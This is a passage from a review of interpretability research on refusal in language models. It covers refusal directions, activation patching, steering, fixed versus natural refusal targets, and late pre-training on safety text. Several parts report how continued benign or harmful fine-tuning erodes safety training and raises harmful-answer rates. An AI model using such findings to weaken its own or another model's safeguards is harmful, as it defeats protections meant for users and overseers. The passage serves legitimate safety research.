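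The reasoning versions also differed in the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests. In Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, this distance, relative to the typical length of an activation, peaked between about layers 22 and 30 and shrank in later layers. In those trained with reasoning SFT, it rose gradually through the network.

Timing may explain part of this difference. A model that reasons in writing before it answers doesn't need to have decided to refuse by the end of the prompt, so a direction computed from the prompt may contain less of the decision to refuse and more of the recognition that the request is harmful. But Llama's reasoning version sometimes refused direct harmful requests with no visible reasoning, and its direction was also distinct. Computing the direction just before the answer, after the reasoning, would show how much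 of the difference remains.

These results are good evidence that pre-training doesn't determine where the refusal direction ends up. They are weaker evidence about why each direction moved away from the starting model's. The researchers didn't train a copy on the Alpaca prompts alone, so learning to follow instructions might explain much of the movement the directions share. They also didn't measure AUROCs or test one version's direction in another, so the models' ability to recognise harm could have stayed the same throughout.

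#### Where the trained models produce refusals

Nguyen and colleagues looked for the layers that cause refusals with activation patching, which replaces an activation from a harmful prompt with the corresponding one from a harmless prompt. They measured how much the model favoured a refusing word over a complying one, on a logarithmic scale:

effect = (patched − harmful) / (harmless − harmful)

If this preference is 4 for the harmful prompt, −2 for the harmless one and 1 after the replacement, the effect is (1 − 4) / (−2 − 4) = 0.5. The replacement removed half the difference between the two prompts.

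The effects were largest in the late layers of every version. Eight of the nine versions also had a positive effect at the first layer, which the researchers took as a sign that pre-training had already embedded concepts of harm. This reading is generous, because replacing an activation at the first layer replaces information about the prompt's words before the network has processed them much, so it could change the answer however the model came to recognise harm. Running the same test on the starting models would have been more relevant, but the results cover only the trained versions.

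Patching individual components gave different patterns for each objective. In Llama after SFT, one attention head in layer 30 had the largest effect, at −0.33. The minus sign means that the head works against refusal. The same head had effects of −0.20 in the reasoning version and −0.15 after ORPO. In the reasoning version, the MLP in layer 31 dominated, with an effect of +0.90. Finding the same head in all three versions suggests that they inherited its role from the starting model and that each objective adjusted it, though only a test of the starting model could confirm this.

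In Gemma, SFT and ORPO spread the effect fairly evenly over many components, while the reasoning version had a few strong ones, some promoting refusal and some opposing it. MLPs mattered most in all three Qwen versions. The ranking of components was unstable in the SFT and ORPO versions of Gemma. When the researchers resampled the prompts, the new rankings had average correlations with the original of only 0.45 and 0.39 respectively, compared with 0.93 for the reasoning version. Even repeating the evaluation of one Gemma model changed its response to 18 of 256 harmless prompts from refusal to compliance.

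The paper also compares steering in two groups of layers. The first group is where the refusal direction is largest, which the researchers associate with recognising harm. The second is where patching has the largest effect, which they associate with carrying out the refusal. In Gemma's reasoning version, adding the direction in the recognition layers lowered harmful answers from 36.0% to 17.2%, compared with a fall from 38.0% to 32.8% in the execution layers. The same pattern appeared in Qwen after SFT, where adding it in the recognition layers lowered harmful answers from 32.8% to 5.6%. However, Qwen's accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test also fell, from 59% to 30%, so some of the drop in harmful answers may be due to general damage to the model.

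The steering result fits the two-part account, since later layers can still act on a signal added where recognition peaks. It doesn't establish that the signal represents harm, because the researchers labelled the layers by the size of a difference in means, which can also include refusal.

The study doesn't provide the missing evidence on RLHF because the researchers excluded online preference methods. They thought data generated during training would spoil the comparison between objectives.

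### Changing only the words of the refusal

Developers can keep the training objective the same and vary the target responses to harmful requests. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) asked whether fixed refusals make safety training easier to undo. They trained Llama-3-8B on a mix of benign and harmful prompts, and gave the harmful prompts one of three targets: a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the request, or a natural response that addresses the specific request.

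The model learned both fixed sentences within about 100 steps and produced them almost perfectly for harmful prompts it hadn't seen. It learned to answer harmful prompts with a meaningless response about as easily as with a refusal. One would expect this if the model could already tell which prompts were harmful and only had to learn what to write. The result isn't conclusive, because the reported test covers only harmful prompts, and the model might also have learned to recognise them by their style.

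Zhang and colleagues then compared how strongly each target would push the model's weights at the start of training. They used four harmful prompts and calculated the gradient for the output head, the final matrix that converts activations into token scores:

| Target | Loss | Gradient size | Cosine with fixed refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | 6.74 | 58.6 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated fixed sentence | 7.09 | 54.4 | 0.30 |
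| Fixed explanation of a refusal | 4.30 | 26.2 | 0.23 |
| Natural response | 1.23 | 7.3 | −0.05 |

A low loss means that the model already assigned the target a high probability. Natural responses needed much smaller changes than stock refusals, and those changes were in a nearly unrelated direction. But the output head comes after the last layer, so its gradients concern how the model writes its reply and don't show what happens to its representation of the request. The comparison also can't separate the effect of natural wording from the effect of length.

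The paper's main experiments concern behaviour. The researchers trained three base models on 9,000 benign and 1,000 harmful prompts, then continued training on 10,000 benign ones. The table gives the share of harmful answers on AdvBench before and after this continued training:

| Model | Fixed refusals, before | Fixed refusals, after | Natural responses, before | Natural responses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
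| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3% | 74.8% | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% | 86.5% | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9% | 79.8% | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Training on natural responses led to fewer harmful answers than training on fixed refusals at both measurements in all three models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models retain this kind of safety training better, but the changes clearly support that claim only for Llama, where harmful answers rose by 25.5 points with natural responses and 38.0 with fixed refusals. In Mistral, the increases were 59.6 and 62.6 points. In Qwen, the increase was larger with natural responses, at 29.9 points compared with 25.6, and the final rate was lower because the starting rate was lower.

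The models' internal representations of the harmful and benign prompts may have remained just as distinct while the models became less safe. Probing the checkpoints from before and after the benign training would help show whether the models had stopped recognising harm or had only stopped refusing.

### The same refusals after different training

Unlike the experiments above, which vary the safety training or compare models before and after it, *DANGERLENS* keeps the safety training the same and varies the training that came before it. The researchers trained one copy of Qwen1.5 to respond safely to 1,000 prompts. They trained another copy on harmful responses to the same prompts first, then gave it the same safety training. They repeated the experiment three times at each of three model sizes (0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters).

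Both copies ended up giving harmful answers to fewer than 0.5% of HarmBench prompts on average. To look for differences behind the refusals, the researchers used a Jacobian lens, which estimates how an activation in a middle layer would affect the final layer and converts the result into tokens. They took the 20 highest-ranked tokens at four points in each reply. They then had a language model identify which tokens named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it, without telling it which copy the tokens came from.

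The test used 800 prompts in eight categories of harm. Across a band of middle and late layers, the copy with earlier harmful training averaged more such tokens at every model size. The difference was 0.07, 0.11 and 0.07 tokens per list of 20 for the small, medium and large models, so even the largest difference was only about one extra token in every nine or ten lists. The difference was positive in 21 of the 24 combinations of model size and harm category, and close to zero at the first layer.

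These models evidently differ internally even though they refuse almost equally often, but the interpretation of that difference depends on the lens. In one run at each size, the researchers replaced the lens with a simpler method that converts activations directly into tokens. The difference fell from 0.12 to 0.05 in the 4B model and from 0.10 to 0.04 in the 7B model, and it vanished in the smallest model. When they used a lens fitted to the original model for both copies, the difference grew. Human reviewers confirmed 107 of 110 explicit hazard terms in a sample of the judgements, so the tokens were mostly relevant to the prompts, but this doesn't validate the lens.

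The measurement also concerns the reply more than the request. Each model wrote its own refusal, and the researchers read activations at the start of that text and a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through. The copy with earlier harmful training might have more harmful words in its activations because it describes the danger in more detail while refusing. Giving both copies the same reply and comparing them at the same tokens would rule this out. The study also doesn't test whether the models use these concepts in deciding to refuse.

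When the researchers later trained both copies on harmful examples, the copy with earlier exposure initially lost more of its safety. At the first measurement, the 4B copy with earlier exposure gave harmful answers to 44.8% of prompts, compared with 32.9% for the other 4B copy. With more of this training, the gap disappeared in the 4B models but remained in the 7B models. These results describe the models' behaviour and don't show how their internal representations changed.

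Safety training in general may not leave harmful knowledge so accessible. With the stated batch sizes, the safety training took only about 16 updates, compared with 250 for the earlier harmful training. A developer's safety training is far longer and might remove more of the difference. The researchers also gave the comparison copy no extra harmless training to match those 250 updates, so some of the difference could come from additional training of any kind.

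### The last part of pre-training

*Similar Models Learn Differently* varies an even earlier stage, pre-training. The researchers took OLMo 2 1B after about 49 billion tokens and trained the six branches described earlier, each on 500 million more tokens from a different source. The safety branch trained on harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses, and critiques or revisions of those drafts, rather than on stock refusals. Every branch then went through the same SFT, which included refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs.

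After SFT, the safety branch refused harmful requests no more often than the branch trained on ordinary web text. DPO then made both refuse much less, but the safety branch lost less of its refusal:

| Harmful prompts | Refusal lost in DPO, web branch | Refusal lost in DPO, safety branch |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 points | 8.4 points |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 points | 27.8 points |
| XSTest, unsafe | 51.9 points | 35.7 points |
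| Average | 32.2 points | 24.0 points |

These figures come from three training runs per branch. The researchers removed test prompts that also appeared in the safety branch's data, so memorization of those prompts is unlikely to explain the result. They scored refusals by searching for stock phrases, but a separate classifier agreed with this method on 97–99% of responses and also found a similar advantage for the safety branch.

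The other four branches, including one trained on written principles and discussions of how AI systems should behave, gained little or no protection. The researchers also trained two branches on the same safety and web text in opposite orders, and the protection appeared only when the safety text came last. The difference between the web and safety branches also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a mathematical task, and when they used DPO on a second model, Pythia 1B.

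The effect may be small in a finished commercial model. The extra text was about 1% of the training before it, and the protection fell almost to zero when that share was a few hundredths of a percent. Developers now pre-train even small models on trillions of tokens, so they might need far more safety text at the end to get the same result. They could add it during mid-training, which takes a much larger share of the computation.

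The reported measurements cover refusals and other behaviour, so they don't show what the safety text changed inside the model. The text may have improved the representation of harm, giving the refusals learned in SFT a more stable signal to depend on, or it may have made the later layers that produce refusals harder to alter. Comparing the SFT checkpoints of the web and safety branches could help distinguish these explanations, because the two refuse at nearly the same rate and have had the same post-training. If probes separated harmful requests equally well in both, and continued to do so after DPO, the difference between the branches would more likely lie in how the models turn recognition into refusal.
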